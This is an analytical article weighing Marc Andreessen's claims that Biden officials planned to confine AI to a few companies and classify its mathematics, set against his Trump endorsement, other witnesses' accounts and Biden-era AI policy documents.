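# Marc Andreessen's account of the Biden administration's AI meetings and his support for Donald Trump

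## The July 2024 endorsement and the reasons given for it

Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, says that Biden administration officials told him and his business partner Ben Horowitz in May 2024 that the government would confine AI to two or three companies under its control. He says they also told them it could classify the mathematics behind the technology, and that these meetings were the deciding factor in his endorsement of Donald Trump two months later. Critics dispute his account, partly because no recording or minutes of the meetings are known to exist, and partly because they think the two men backed Trump for money and access.

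In November 2024, after the election, the podcaster Joe Rogan asked Andreessen what a person does after leaving a meeting like the ones he described with the Biden administration about AI. "You endorse Donald Trump," Andreessen answered, in a clip that Power Line's *Is it still a conspiracy theory if it's true* (2024) included. But when he and Ben Horowitz announced the endorsement in July, they gave three reasons, one of which was AI.

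### The two men and their firm

Andreessen helped write Mosaic, the first widely used graphical web browser, and co-founded the browser company Netscape, according to Noahpinion's *Marc Andreessen, VC and tech pioneer*. In 2009 he and Horowitz, a former Netscape colleague, founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z. A venture capital firm buys shares in young companies and makes money when a few of them grow very large or when a bigger company buys them. Andreessen's investments have included Airbnb, Pinterest, Slack and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The firm's crypto arm was worth $7.6 billion in May 2024, according to Schwartz (2024). The firm also owns a stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Andreessen sits on the board of Facebook's parent company, Meta. Axios' *Tech's billionaires warm to Trump* raised both ties as complications when the endorsement came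 out.

For most of his life, Andreessen called himself a "normie Democrat". He backed Bill Clinton, Al Gore, John Kerry, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton, according to Metacast's *Big Tech’s Big Bet on Trump*, a transcript of a New York Times podcast. LittleSis, a database of political and business ties, lists a $250,000 donation from him to an account of the Democratic National Committee, but also $200,000 to Restore Our Future, which supported the Republican Mitt Romney in 2012.

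Several terms recur in Andreessen's statements on AI policy. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed in training a model, and governments have used it as a rough proxy for the model's capability. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can run or modify it. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation ends up serving the established firms it was meant to govern.

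### What he objected to before May 2024

In June 2023 Andreessen published an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, in which he called the fear of AI a moral panic and argued that large companies, startups and open-source developers should all be free to build AI as fast as they could. He also warned that the heads of big AI companies stood to profit from rules that created a cartel of government-approved suppliers. He wrote this eleven months before the meetings that he later said confirmed his fear of a cartel.

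On Rogan's show in July 2023, Andreessen described having two different conversations about AI with the same official (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*). In the first, the government came across as "very much hating the tech companies" and wanting to damage them. Once he brought up China, the official wanted American AI companies to win.

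The most useful evidence from this period is an interview Andreessen gave to the economist Tyler Cowen, recorded at an a16z event on 30 January 2024. Cowen asked for the best and worst of Biden's AI directive, Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023 and Trump repealed in January 2025. Andreessen said in Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024) that the best thing about the order was that it "didn't overtly attempt to kill AI". He said that people had discussed much worse ideas while drafting it, and he called its direct commands "quite benign". He complained that it invited about 15 agencies to claim authority over AI in undefined ways, which he expected to cause a long period of confusion. He preferred to leave the technology alone and regulate its uses, most of which the law already covers. For example, a drug designed with AI needs the same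 approval as any other drug.

Six months later he was describing the same order, its text unchanged, as the foundation of a cartel. His own account could explain the shift, since officials could have told him in May how they meant to use the order. But the election was also closer by then, and he had come to know the other candidate. The Cowen interview isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. It does show that his general objections (cartels, regulating technology instead of its uses, too many agencies) came before his alarm.

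### The case they made in July 2024

Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) set out their firm's political position in *The Little Tech Agenda* on 5 July. "Little Tech" is their name for startups, as opposed to large established companies. They argued that successful companies try to keep out new competitors by seeking regulatory capture, and that bad government policy had become the biggest threat to startups. They promised to support or oppose politicians solely on their policies toward startups, regardless of party.

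Their complaints about the federal government came to six:

- agencies were using investigations and prosecutions to hobble the blockchain industry;
- agencies were getting permission to do the same to AI;
- regulators were pressing banks to drop startups they disliked;
- regulators were blocking big companies from buying startups;
- defense and intelligence purchasing favored large incumbents;
- the administration had proposed a tax on unrealized capital gains, meaning increases in the value of assets that the owner has not sold.

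The essay has one line about AI. It doesn't mention meetings in Washington, classified mathematics or a plan for two or three companies, although Andreessen and Horowitz had held those meetings some weeks earlier. The fourth complaint is also hard to reconcile with the others, because selling a startup to a large company makes that company larger. Such sales are, however, one of the main ways a venture firm makes money.

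The endorsement came on 16 July in *Trump Vs. Biden*, a podcast of about 91 minutes (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024). The timed chapter list published with the recording allows a rough estimate of how much of the case concerned AI (The Ben & Marc Show, 2024).

| Subject | Minutes | Share of the recording |
|---|---|---|
| AI: its importance, the 2023 AI order, Trump's position, regulation | 19.5 | 22% |
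| AI and military technology | 3.7 | 4% |
| Crypto, with a short chapter on Trump and new industries | 14.8 | 16% |
| Taxation of startups | 13.4 | 15% |
| Everything else, including the attempt on Trump's life | 39.2 | 43% |

AI was the largest single subject, taking up between a fifth and a quarter of the hour-and-a-half recording. This estimate is rough because it relies on chapter titles, and speakers may stray from the listed topic. The time spent on a subject also doesn't measure its importance. Tax took the least time of the three main subjects, but Andreessen called it the "final straw" and said it "tipped me hard", according to Hetzner's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, the fullest written account of the episode.

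The tax argument concerned a Treasury proposal to tax unrealized gains at 25% a year for people worth more than $100 million. A founder's wealth is mostly stock in one private company, whose paper value rises whenever new investors pay a higher price. As the two men described the tax, a wealthy founder whose stake gained $40 million that way would owe $10 million without having the cash to pay it. Andreessen said founders would have to keep selling off pieces of their companies, so sensible people would go and work for Google instead, and venture capital would end. He also expected the threshold to fall and the rate to rise over time.

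The reason Andreessen emphasized changed between July, when he said the final straw was a tax, and November, when he said the deciding event was a set of meetings about AI. Both accounts can be true, since he said the tax came on top of everything else, and the July podcast already included his report that officials had threatened to classify areas of mathematics, so he did not invent that part after the election.

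On crypto, they complained that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, was trying to crush the industry through case-by-case enforcement without clear rules. They also objected to Biden's veto of a bill, supported by the Democratic Senate majority leader, that would have made it easier for banks to hold customers' crypto. Hetzner points out that they didn't mention the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX in a criminal fraud or the part venture firms played in the run on Silicon Valley Bank. Both gave regulators some reason to look harder at the industry.

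On AI, Andreessen and Horowitz argued that the 2023 AI order would regulate computing on a scale that only firms like Microsoft and Google could reach, and so let those firms dominate the field. Andreessen called the result an "OPEC of AI", after the cartel of oil-producing states. Horowitz compared writing rules for imagined future systems to banning cars because someone might one day build an uncontrollable one that goes 500 miles an hour.

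The two men had raised these subjects with Trump in person. Andreessen said they had a three-hour dinner with him at Bedminster, his golf club in New Jersey, ten days before the podcast. They recorded the podcast after the shooting of 13 July, so the dinner was between about 3 and 6 July, within days of the essay that promised to judge politicians regardless of party. On the podcast, Andreessen read out the Republican platform's promise to repeal the "dangerous" 2023 AI order and to support AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". Horowitz called it a good plan, then recalled Trump telling them that AI was very scary but America had to win, because the alternative was China winning.

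In Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, the technology writer Mike Masnick quotes this part of the podcast at length and says that Trump rewrote part of his platform after the dinner. But in the passages he quotes, Andreessen says only that they discussed the topics with Trump and "confirmed all this".

### The donations

Andreessen had spoken at a Trump fundraiser in June, Fortune (2024) reported, so his first public step came after the May meetings and before the dinner. After the podcast, Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $2.5 million to Right For America, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with a candidate). Trump allies had formed the group that January, according to *Right for America* (2024), a profile from the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Andreessen gave another $844,600, the federal limit, to Trump's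 campaign and the Republican Party. These figures come from election filings that Bloomberg reviewed in October for *Silicon Valley’s Andreessen, Horowitz Give Millions to Trump* (2024), which dates the first gifts to within days of Kamala Harris replacing Biden as the Democratic candidate.

LittleSis lists a higher figure for Andreessen's donations to Right For America, $4.5 million. Another $2 million given after the October filings would explain the difference, but LittleSis gives no dates in that list, so $2.5 million is the safer figure.

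In May 2024 a16z announced a $25 million gift to Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, ten times what either founder gave to Right For America in those filings. The founders gave comparable sums for AI policy only after the 2024 election, when each gave $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

In a letter to his staff on 4 October 2024, which Axios' *Scoop* (2024) printed, Horowitz said that he and his wife Felicia would make a "significant donation" to groups supporting Harris. He said he was donating because Harris was a friend he had known for more than ten years. He said the firm's position would not change because she had not yet stated her technology policy, and he repeated that the Biden administration had been "exceptionally destructive", especially on crypto and AI.

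The gift appears to have gone through. LittleSis' *Black PAC* records $2.5 million from Horowitz to BlackPAC on 7 October, the same amount he had given to the pro-Trump group. ProPublica's *Blackpac Independent Expenditures* (2024) found that BlackPAC spent most of its money, about $20.8 million, supporting Harris. Horowitz, one of the two men who attended the May 2024 meetings, therefore funded both sides of the election.

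### Access, money or policy

Masnick thinks the policy reasons were a cover. Writing in 2026, after the Trump administration had itself restricted the release of AI models, he says he can find no public sign of regret from Andreessen or Horowitz. He thinks their real motive came out in a part of the podcast that had little to do with policy, where they complained about people who would not meet them. They had tried and failed to meet Biden. They had asked at least half a dozen times to meet Gary Gensler, the SEC chair, and had enlisted a colleague who once shared an office with him. Trump gave them dinner, and his daughter Ivanka and her children had been guests at Horowitz's house. Masnick also quotes the investor Jason Calacanis, who told an interviewer that people in Silicon Valley were so upset with Biden "because Biden didn't return their calls."

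Calacanis was describing a whole class of investors, though, and was not speaking for Andreessen or Horowitz. The podcast passage also suggests that the White House had not shut them out. In it, Horowitz says they met Jeff Zients, the chief of staff; Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser; and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. That is more access than almost any other investor gets. They may still have resented being refused a meeting with the president, but they could have objected to the policy too, since people who want a policy changed also want to meet whoever can change it.

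Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, made the charge of financial interest on 11 July, before the endorsement. He noted that a16z had put nearly $50 million into political committees since December, most of it into Fairshake. The founders hardly dispute the charge. Horowitz said on the podcast that "the future of our business" was at stake, along with the future of technology and of America. Critics reject his assumption that those three things go together.

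Masnick also points out that Andreessen sits on the board of Meta, which Masnick calls the most anti-Little Tech company around. This is a fair objection to the slogan, but weaker evidence of Andreessen's motive on AI. If the government had meant to favor two or three AI companies, Meta and OpenAI would have been among the obvious candidates, and Andreessen had an interest in both. But his firm makes its money by funding new companies, so it still had more to lose than to gain from such a plan, and its founders could sincerely believe in a danger that also threatened their income. Their convictions and income overlap even more plainly on crypto and tax, which together took up more of the podcast than AI did.

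## What Andreessen said happened, and what others said

Andreessen described the May 2024 meetings at least four times between July 2024 and January 2025, and Horowitz retold one part of the story in February 2026. Both men have been fairly consistent about an official's reply on classified mathematics. Andreessen has been less consistent in his claim about the number of AI companies. In July 2024 he said Biden's policy would lead to two or three protected companies, but after the election he said officials had told him outright that this was their plan.

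| When and to whom | Whom they met | Companies and startups | Classified mathematics | How the speaker presents the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024, the firm's own podcast | Zients, Sullivan and Raimondo, among others | Policy would make two or three companies permanent monopolies and destroy startups | The government would classify any area of math that was heading in a bad direction | "This was verbatim", about the mathematics |
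| November 2024, Joe Rogan | "They" | Two or three companies under full government control; "don't even start startups" | Not in the exchange that circulated | "They told us" |
| December 2024, Bari Weiss | Officials in Washington | A few companies close to the government; he should stop funding AI startups | The government would do it if it decided it needed to | As direct speech |
| January 2025, Ross Douthat | "Very senior people in the White House" | Two or three large companies that the government controls; "no start-ups" | The government would do it if it needed to | As direct speech, in full sentences |
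| February 2026, Horowitz to an interviewer | One official, "he" | Not part of the question | "Yes, we can do that" | "I can tell you what was said" |

In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Andreessen*, from January 2025, Andreessen also accused the Biden administration more broadly of "soft authoritarianism" and of deliberately crippling important American industries. He returned to Rogan's show in May 2026. Shortform's *#2501* (2026), a summary of that interview, covers crime, taxes, energy and AI but doesn't mention the meetings. Because it is a short summary of a long conversation, the omission is weak evidence that he had stopped telling the story.

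### The reply about mathematics

The exchange seems to have grown out of an argument about the 2023 AI order, which used training compute to decide which developers had to report to the government. Training compute is counted in arithmetic operations, so the two investors described the order as a limit on math. In the chapter list from The Ben & Marc Show (2024), the longest AI chapter of the July podcast is titled "Discussion on Executive Order limiting math operations in AI".

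According to Fortune's (2024) report on the podcast, the two men had warned officials that regulating AI as a technology, rather than its uses, could lead to a ban on some kinds of higher math. Andreessen said officials replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era, that this research "vanished", and that the government was "absolutely capable of doing that again for AI". He said he couldn't tolerate the idea of linear algebra, the branch of math that AI models mostly run on, becoming a state secret.

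Andreessen called this quotation verbatim, but he gave Weiss and Douthat different wordings, so it is safer to treat every version as the gist of what was said. He used one phrase, about classifying entire areas of physics, in July, December and January. He may have remembered a striking remark accurately, or he may have settled early on a way of telling the story.

Horowitz gave his version in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026). AWG, the interviewer, asked whether he and Andreessen had heard of "plans to classify AI progress". Horowitz said he had argued to a White House official that AI is math at its core, so restricting models meant outlawing some math, or too much of it. The official said, "Yes, we can do that," and added that the government had done so with nuclear physics in the 1940s and that some of the work was still secret. Horowitz said his jaw hit the floor.

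In Fortune's report, the Douthat interview and Horowitz's version, it was the investors who brought up math. They offered it as an absurd consequence of regulation, and the official didn't find it absurd. That makes the remark a retort rather than an announcement, since an official can insist that the government has a power without planning to use it.

The retellings differ on the threat to classify mathematics, which became milder over time. In Andreessen's July account, the official said the government *would* classify any area of math that was leading in a bad direction. By January the threat had become conditional, and in Horowitz's account the official says only that the government *can* classify math.

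Horowitz also attended the meetings, but he isn't an independent witness. He is Andreessen's business partner and made the same endorsement on the same podcast. He was also speaking 21 months after the meetings. But his account is less dramatic than Andreessen's, and if he had only wanted to back up the story, he could have repeated the stronger version.

### The two or three companies

Andreessen referred to two or three companies from the start. In *The moral bankruptcy of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, an article for The Verge about the July podcast, Lopatto quotes him saying the administration's approach would "enshrine" as permanent monopolies the two or three companies "that they believe are the only companies that matter". He said the startups beneath them would die. Here he attributes a belief to officials and predicts what their policy will do.

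Fortune quotes another passage from the same podcast that is hard to reconcile with what Andreessen said later. After warning that the 2023 AI order would create a cartel, he asked, "Is this ignorance or is this malevolence?" If officials had told him two months earlier that they would pick two or three companies and shut everyone else out, he would already have known they were acting deliberately.

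He could have meant the question rhetorically. He might also have held something back while Biden was still in office, though he was not too cautious to quote the remark about mathematics in the same recording. Neither Fortune nor Lopatto reports that officials told the two men not to start or fund AI companies. They quote only a few sentences from nearly 20 minutes on AI, so the recording could include that instruction, but it would be odd for both reporters to omit it.

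By November, Andreessen was describing an order when he told Rogan about the meetings. According to Inside Analysis's transcript, he called them the most alarming meetings he had ever been in and said officials had told him not to bother with startups, "because there's no way they can succeed. There's no way we're going to permit ..." Andreessen presented these as one claim, but a market forecaster could make the first statement, while only someone who meant to stop startups could make the second.

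He also left it unclear who "they" were. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen tells Joe Rogan that Silicon Valley is split in half*, replaced the pronoun with "regulators". Hetzner put the passage after a list of agencies that had pursued crypto and consumer finance, and did not mention AI in that part of the article. Inside Analysis interpreted the same words as being about AI and the White House, which fits what Andreessen said before and after. Hetzner asked the White House for a response and got none.

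Andreessen gave his fullest account to Douthat, a New York Times columnist, on 17 January 2025. Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* reprints a long extract. Andreessen said that he and Horowitz went to Washington in May 2024, couldn't see Biden, and met senior staff "in the inner core". He said that they explained their concerns about AI, and the staff answered that AI would be "a function of two or three large companies" that the government would directly regulate and control, and that the days of writing code and releasing it on the internet were over.

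The officials in this version speak of a "national agenda on A.I." that they will carry out "in the Biden administration and in the second term". People rarely talk like this in meetings, so it sounds more like Andreessen's own summary, put into the first person. Douthat had just suggested that Biden had a milder aim, to lead the world in AI while keeping dangerous technology from America's enemies. Andreessen laughed and said that would have been great compared to what they got.

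### What other people said

Neither man says who made the disputed remarks in any of the versions above. Senior officials often bring staff to meetings, so the remarks may have come from someone other than Zients, Sullivan or Raimondo.

Some of the earliest doubt came from a writer who liked what Andreessen was saying. Power Line (2024), a conservative blog, found the AI part of the Rogan interview "not at all clear" and asked who exactly had laid out such a plan. The writer concluded, "It sounds like it, but that seems improbable," and wanted to ask many more questions. Hot Air (2024), another conservative site, expressed no such doubt. Its writer had long predicted a Chinese-style social credit system in America and thought Andreessen had confirmed this.

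Some people who follow AI safety also believed the story, for a different reason. One online commenter argued that if officials had said this to Andreessen, they must have said it to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, too. That might explain why the company had become less open about its progress, the commenter wrote, while acknowledging that Andreessen might be exaggerating.

Altman's account goes against that argument. He told Weiss that he had been in meetings with the administration and had heard no such plan. Any list of two or three chosen companies in 2024 would almost certainly have included OpenAI, and the government could hardly have run such a scheme without telling the companies in it. Altman did have a reason to deny it, since admitting that the government had offered him a protected market would have embarrassed him. But he also needed the goodwill of the incoming administration,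 which Andreessen supported, so agreeing with Andreessen would have been easier.

Weiss's publication, The Free Press, disclosed in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* that Andreessen and his wife were small early investors in the company. That is no reason to doubt the words she recorded, and she did ask Altman about his claim.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, discussed Andreessen's account with Ezra Klein of the New York Times in 2025. He said he had met Andreessen once. He defended the administration's record on competition and said that scaling, the practice of improving models by training them with more computing power, pushes AI toward big firms. Buchanan had helped make the policies he was defending, and he can't vouch for everything his colleagues said in other meetings. Still, his point about scaling shows how an official could expect a market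 of a few large companies without wanting to create one.

### How the story could have come about

Some of the evidence is consistent with Andreessen's account of the meetings. He told the mathematics story publicly while Biden was still president, on the same podcast where Horowitz named people who could contradict them, and Horowitz has stood by the exchange. Altman's testimony is harder to reconcile with the account, and so is Horowitz's donation that autumn in support of Kamala Harris. Horowitz treated her technology policy as still open, which would be surprising if the administration she served in as vice president had just told him it would end AI startups in its second term. He said he donated out of friendship, though, so the donation doesn't settle the matter.

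Daniel Eth, who writes about AI policy, suggested in June 2026 that Andreessen might have heard a market forecast as a threat. This is plausible because frontier models are expensive to train, and an official who believed that only two or three companies could afford them would also expect the government to regulate those companies closely. Andreessen had also come to Washington expecting hostility. He told Douthat that the government had tried to kill crypto, partly by getting banks to drop its founders, and that he saw "the beginnings" of the same campaign against AI.

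People who favor light regulation also make this forecast. David Sacks, the investor whom Trump put in charge of AI and crypto policy, told Andreessen and Horowitz on their podcast that he worried the market could end up as "a monopoly or duopoly" and that he didn't know what to do about it, according to the transcript in StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026). The same remark could have sounded quite different coming from a Biden official in a tense meeting.

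But if an official really said the government would not *permit* startups to succeed, Andreessen did not simply misunderstand a forecast. The forecast theory can be right only if he changed the official's words as well as the tone.

A third possibility is that one or two officials were talking loosely. This best explains the claim about secret mathematics, because Horowitz describes a single person answering a provocation. It would also explain why Altman heard nothing like it. An AI investor could still reasonably worry about a senior official who treated secret mathematics as a realistic option, whether or not anyone in the government was working on it. Loose talk is a poorer explanation for the claim about two or three companies, because Andreessen says several people explained that to him as a settled agenda.

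Eth also suggested that Andreessen exaggerated the story or made it up. Invention seems unlikely for the mathematics, given how early both men were attached to it. Exaggeration is much more plausible for the ban on startups, a claim that became stronger after the election. By then Andreessen had reasons to want a stronger story. A government plan to abolish his business is a better explanation for backing Trump than the tax proposal he had called the "final straw" in July. He was also close to the people about to write the new policy. The Free Press reported that he had spent about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, since 5 November. He needn't have lied, though, because people often exaggerate a good story as they retell it without noticing.

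An official probably said that the government could classify mathematics as it had classified physics. Someone probably also said that AI would end up in the hands of a few large, heavily regulated companies. The claim that startups would be banned is the weakest part of Andreessen's account, because it rests mainly on his word and he seems to have added it months later.

### The story's return in 2026

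In 2026 Sacks revived the account and tied it to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and Elon Musk helped spread it. Sacks had been criticizing Anthropic since at least 2025. In the podcast with Andreessen and Horowitz, which their firm ran again in July 2026, he accused the company of using fear of AI to achieve regulatory capture.

Sacks's main evidence was a talk by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. According to Sacks, a lawyer in the audience heard Clark admit, while taking questions, that a California transparency law was a step toward the company's real goal, a system in which developers would need approval from Washington before releasing new models. As with the May 2024 meetings, the public account of the damaging remarks comes from a listener who objected to them. Anthropic denied the charge of regulatory capture.

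StationLM's summary of the podcast also lists Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials among Sacks's complaints. Those hires might show that Anthropic and the Biden administration thought alike about AI, or that Anthropic wanted the officials' contacts. They don't show whether anyone in the White House told Andreessen to stop funding startups. The people making the connection also had business interests at stake. Musk's AI business competes with Anthropic, and Andreessen and Horowitz, who hosted Sacks, own part of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

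## Biden's written AI policy and the comparison with classified physics

Biden's officials would have needed a legal means of stopping everyone else to confine AI to two or three companies, such as a licensing requirement for training models or a ban on new developers. None of the AI policies they published between October 2023 and January 2025 gave them that power over companies working in the United States. Later policies focused more on the most capable models, and the last one required a licence to export some of them.

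### What the 2023 AI order required

Biden based the main rule of his 2023 AI order on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Each company had to describe its training plans, its security measures and who held the model's parameters. It also had to share the results of its safety tests, including any on whether the model could copy itself or help people make biological weapons or exploit software flaws.

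The order did not require developers to get a licence or models to pass a set standard, and it gave officials no new power to block a release. It did not limit the number of AI companies or bar startups.

One passage in the order supports Andreessen's fear of what might come next. In section 4.4, Biden asked the Department of Homeland Security for recommendations on "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. So the White House was already considering binding rules when Andreessen called the order's direct commands "quite benign" in January 2024.

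Section 5.3 of the order, on competition, is hard to reconcile with a plan for two or three companies. Biden told every agency making AI policy to promote competition, address concentrated control of key inputs, and stop dominant firms from disadvantaging rivals. He also told the Commerce Department to help startups get data, equipment and technical assistance through its semiconductor programs. This partly supports Ben Buchanan's defense of the administration's record. But much of the section is weakly worded. Agencies were to act "as appropriate", and Biden only encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider new rules. The only funding amount in the section is up to $2 million in prizes for startup accelerators, a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

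Andreessen and Horowitz's own complaints are better evidence that the administration disliked concentration. In *The Little Tech Agenda* they objected that regulators were blocking big companies from buying startups. An administration that wanted two or three companies to own AI would have had little reason to block those purchases.

### How high the threshold was

A standard estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. Training performs roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

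Meta released Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, a week after the endorsement podcast. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is 38% of the threshold. Meta, one of the world's richest companies, could have used two and a half times as much computing on its largest model and still been below the threshold.

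A training run of 10^26 operations would have cost about $140 million in chip rental. A leading AI chip of the time could do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rented for roughly $2 an hour, so the run would have taken 250 billion chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. A company with 16,000 chips would have needed six months. Salaries, data and failed experiments would have added to the cost.

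Very few startups could spend that much. One that could was Elon Musk's xAI, which raised $6 billion in May 2024, the month of the meetings, from investors including a16z. But the high cost weakens the two men's argument that the order would let Microsoft and Google dominate AI, because nearly all startups would fall below the threshold and not have to file the reports.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the order set the reporting threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, which cost about $140,000 at the same prices. Many startups could afford that. One of them, EvolutionaryScale, announced a protein model in June 2024 that had used about ten times the threshold. It also announced $142 million in funding, so the reporting rule had evidently not deterred its investors.

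The complaint that the order limited mathematics therefore misdescribes the rule. The White House counted mathematical operations to measure the size of a project, and then asked for a report. American banks similarly have to report cash transactions above $10,000, but that requirement doesn't limit the transactions themselves.

The banking rule also supports a better version of the complaint, that thresholds tend to stay the same while conditions change. The government set the $10,000 line in the early 1970s and still used it in 2024, after prices had risen about sevenfold. AI changes much faster. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that the computing used for the largest models grew four to five times a year. At fourfold annual growth, a developer at Llama 3.1's level would cross the 10^26 line in about eight months. Cheaper chips would also let smaller companies reach it.

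Biden told the Commerce Department to set its own technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, with 10^26 operations as the initial threshold. The department could have lowered the threshold as well as raised it. When it proposed detailed rules in September 2024, it kept the threshold at 10^26 and asked for quarterly reports.

Andreessen could also argue that reporting is a first step towards licensing, because a government needs to know who is training large models before it can decide who is allowed to. But although the Defense Production Act lets the government gather information from industry, a general licence to train AI models would probably have needed a new law from Congress.

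### The open-weight report, the security memorandum and the export rule

The administration issued another three important AI documents after the May 2024 meetings. Two came from the Commerce Department under Gina Raimondo, and Biden had made his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, jointly responsible for preparing the other. Horowitz said he and Andreessen had met both Raimondo and Sullivan, so these documents are more closely connected to the disputed conversations than most government documents are.

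The first, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), came out on 30 July, two weeks after the endorsement podcast. Biden had requested the report from the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, in his 2023 AI order. In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) backed open-weight models because they make AI tools available to small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals. According to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency assessed the extra risk from publishing a model's weights, separately from the risks of AI in general, and concluded that the government should not restrict their publication.

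Andreessen told Ross Douthat that officials had said the days of writing code and releasing it on the internet were over. About two months after the meetings, the department of one of those officials recommended letting companies keep releasing even powerful models that way. This recommendation is the strongest written evidence against Andreessen's account. The department also wanted the government to monitor the risks of open models and be ready to act if those risks grew, FedScoop reported.

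The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) followed on 24 October. It set a government policy of promoting "progress, innovation, and competition" in American AI. Biden told the National Science Foundation to share computing power and data with universities, nonprofits and independent researchers who would otherwise lack them. He also asked for frontier models to be reviewed before release, but only on a voluntary basis.

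Brainard (2024), in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, credited the country's lead in AI partly to its "innovative private sector" and "dynamic capital allocation". To an economist, venture capital would be a large part of "capital allocation". But she also listed abundant computing power, and the policies she described for power lines and large data centers would mostly help companies that were already big.

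The memorandum deals more with secrecy than the open-weight report does. Biden told agencies to protect American AI companies from foreign spies, and told the committee that reviews foreign investments to consider whether a deal would expose "AI training techniques" or "algorithmic improvements". Those are close to the mathematics that Andreessen was worried about. But the aim was to help companies keep their own secrets from foreign governments, which most of them wanted to do anyway. The memorandum also has a classified annex on sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI.

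The export rule of 13 January 2025, issued a week before Biden left office, is the best evidence for Andreessen's side. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. It also put a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. That threshold had first been used to require reports, and in less than 15 months it was being used to require licences, roughly as critics of thresholds had predicted.

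The licence covered only exports, so an American startup could still train a model of any size at home and sell access to it without seeking permission. The rule also left out open-weight models, which would have been the hardest for two or three companies to control. It probably favored large cloud providers, which could more easily handle the paperwork for building data centers abroad. But the rule had little time to have any effect. The Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

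None of this can show what an official said in a private meeting, or what the White House hoped to do in a second term. Officials who wanted to end AI startups would have had good reason not to publish the idea before an election. Still, the settled agenda Andreessen described would have required legal work and planning across several agencies, which usually produces drafts. In his January 2025 order on AI (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told his AI adviser and others to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. The adviser was David Sacks, who later helped revive Andreessen's story and would have had strong reason to publicize such a plan, but none has come to light. The review could have missed White House papers, which go to the National Archives when a president leaves office, but agencies keep their own files.

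### Whether the government classified whole areas of physics

The official's remark about physics refers to a real and unusual law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, in which Congress created a category of information called "restricted data". As revised in 1954, the category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy. Information in the category is secret until the government removes it.

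Most government secrets exist because an official decided to classify something the government owns or controls, but restricted data is secret without any such decision. If a physicist with no government job works out a bomb design, the law treats the design as secret from the moment it exists. Lawyers call this "born secret". The courts have never settled whether it is constitutional. In 1979 the government stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case when similar information came out elsewhere.

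In *Restricted Data* (2021), the historian Alex Wellerstein traces nuclear secrecy to physicists who began withholding their own papers before the United States had a bomb project. By 1942 research on nuclear fission had disappeared from American journals. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed the absence and guessed the reason. To that extent, the official was right that research "vanished".

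Some of the secrecy was temporary, and it never covered all of nuclear physics. The US Army published a long account of the science behind the bomb in August 1945, within days of using it. Universities continued to teach nuclear physics, and physicists continued to publish research on the nucleus. The government kept weapon designs and methods of making bomb fuel secret. It also kept much of reactor science secret until the mid-1950s, and research on controlled fusion, which scientists hoped would produce electricity, until 1958. Fusion is the best example for the official's side, because the government kept most of that field secret for several years, including work with peaceful aims.

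The law could also apply to private companies. Around 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission told KMS, a company that wanted to develop laser fusion, that its scientists' ideas were restricted data. KMS had to accept the commission's secrecy rules to continue. An AI investor who knew that story would have had reason to take the official's remark seriously.

But in May 2024, the government had no similar law for AI. The presidential order on ordinary classification covered only information the government owned, produced or controlled, and it barred officials from classifying basic research not clearly related to national security. An official who said the government could "do that again" was either wrong about its existing powers or thinking of a new law.

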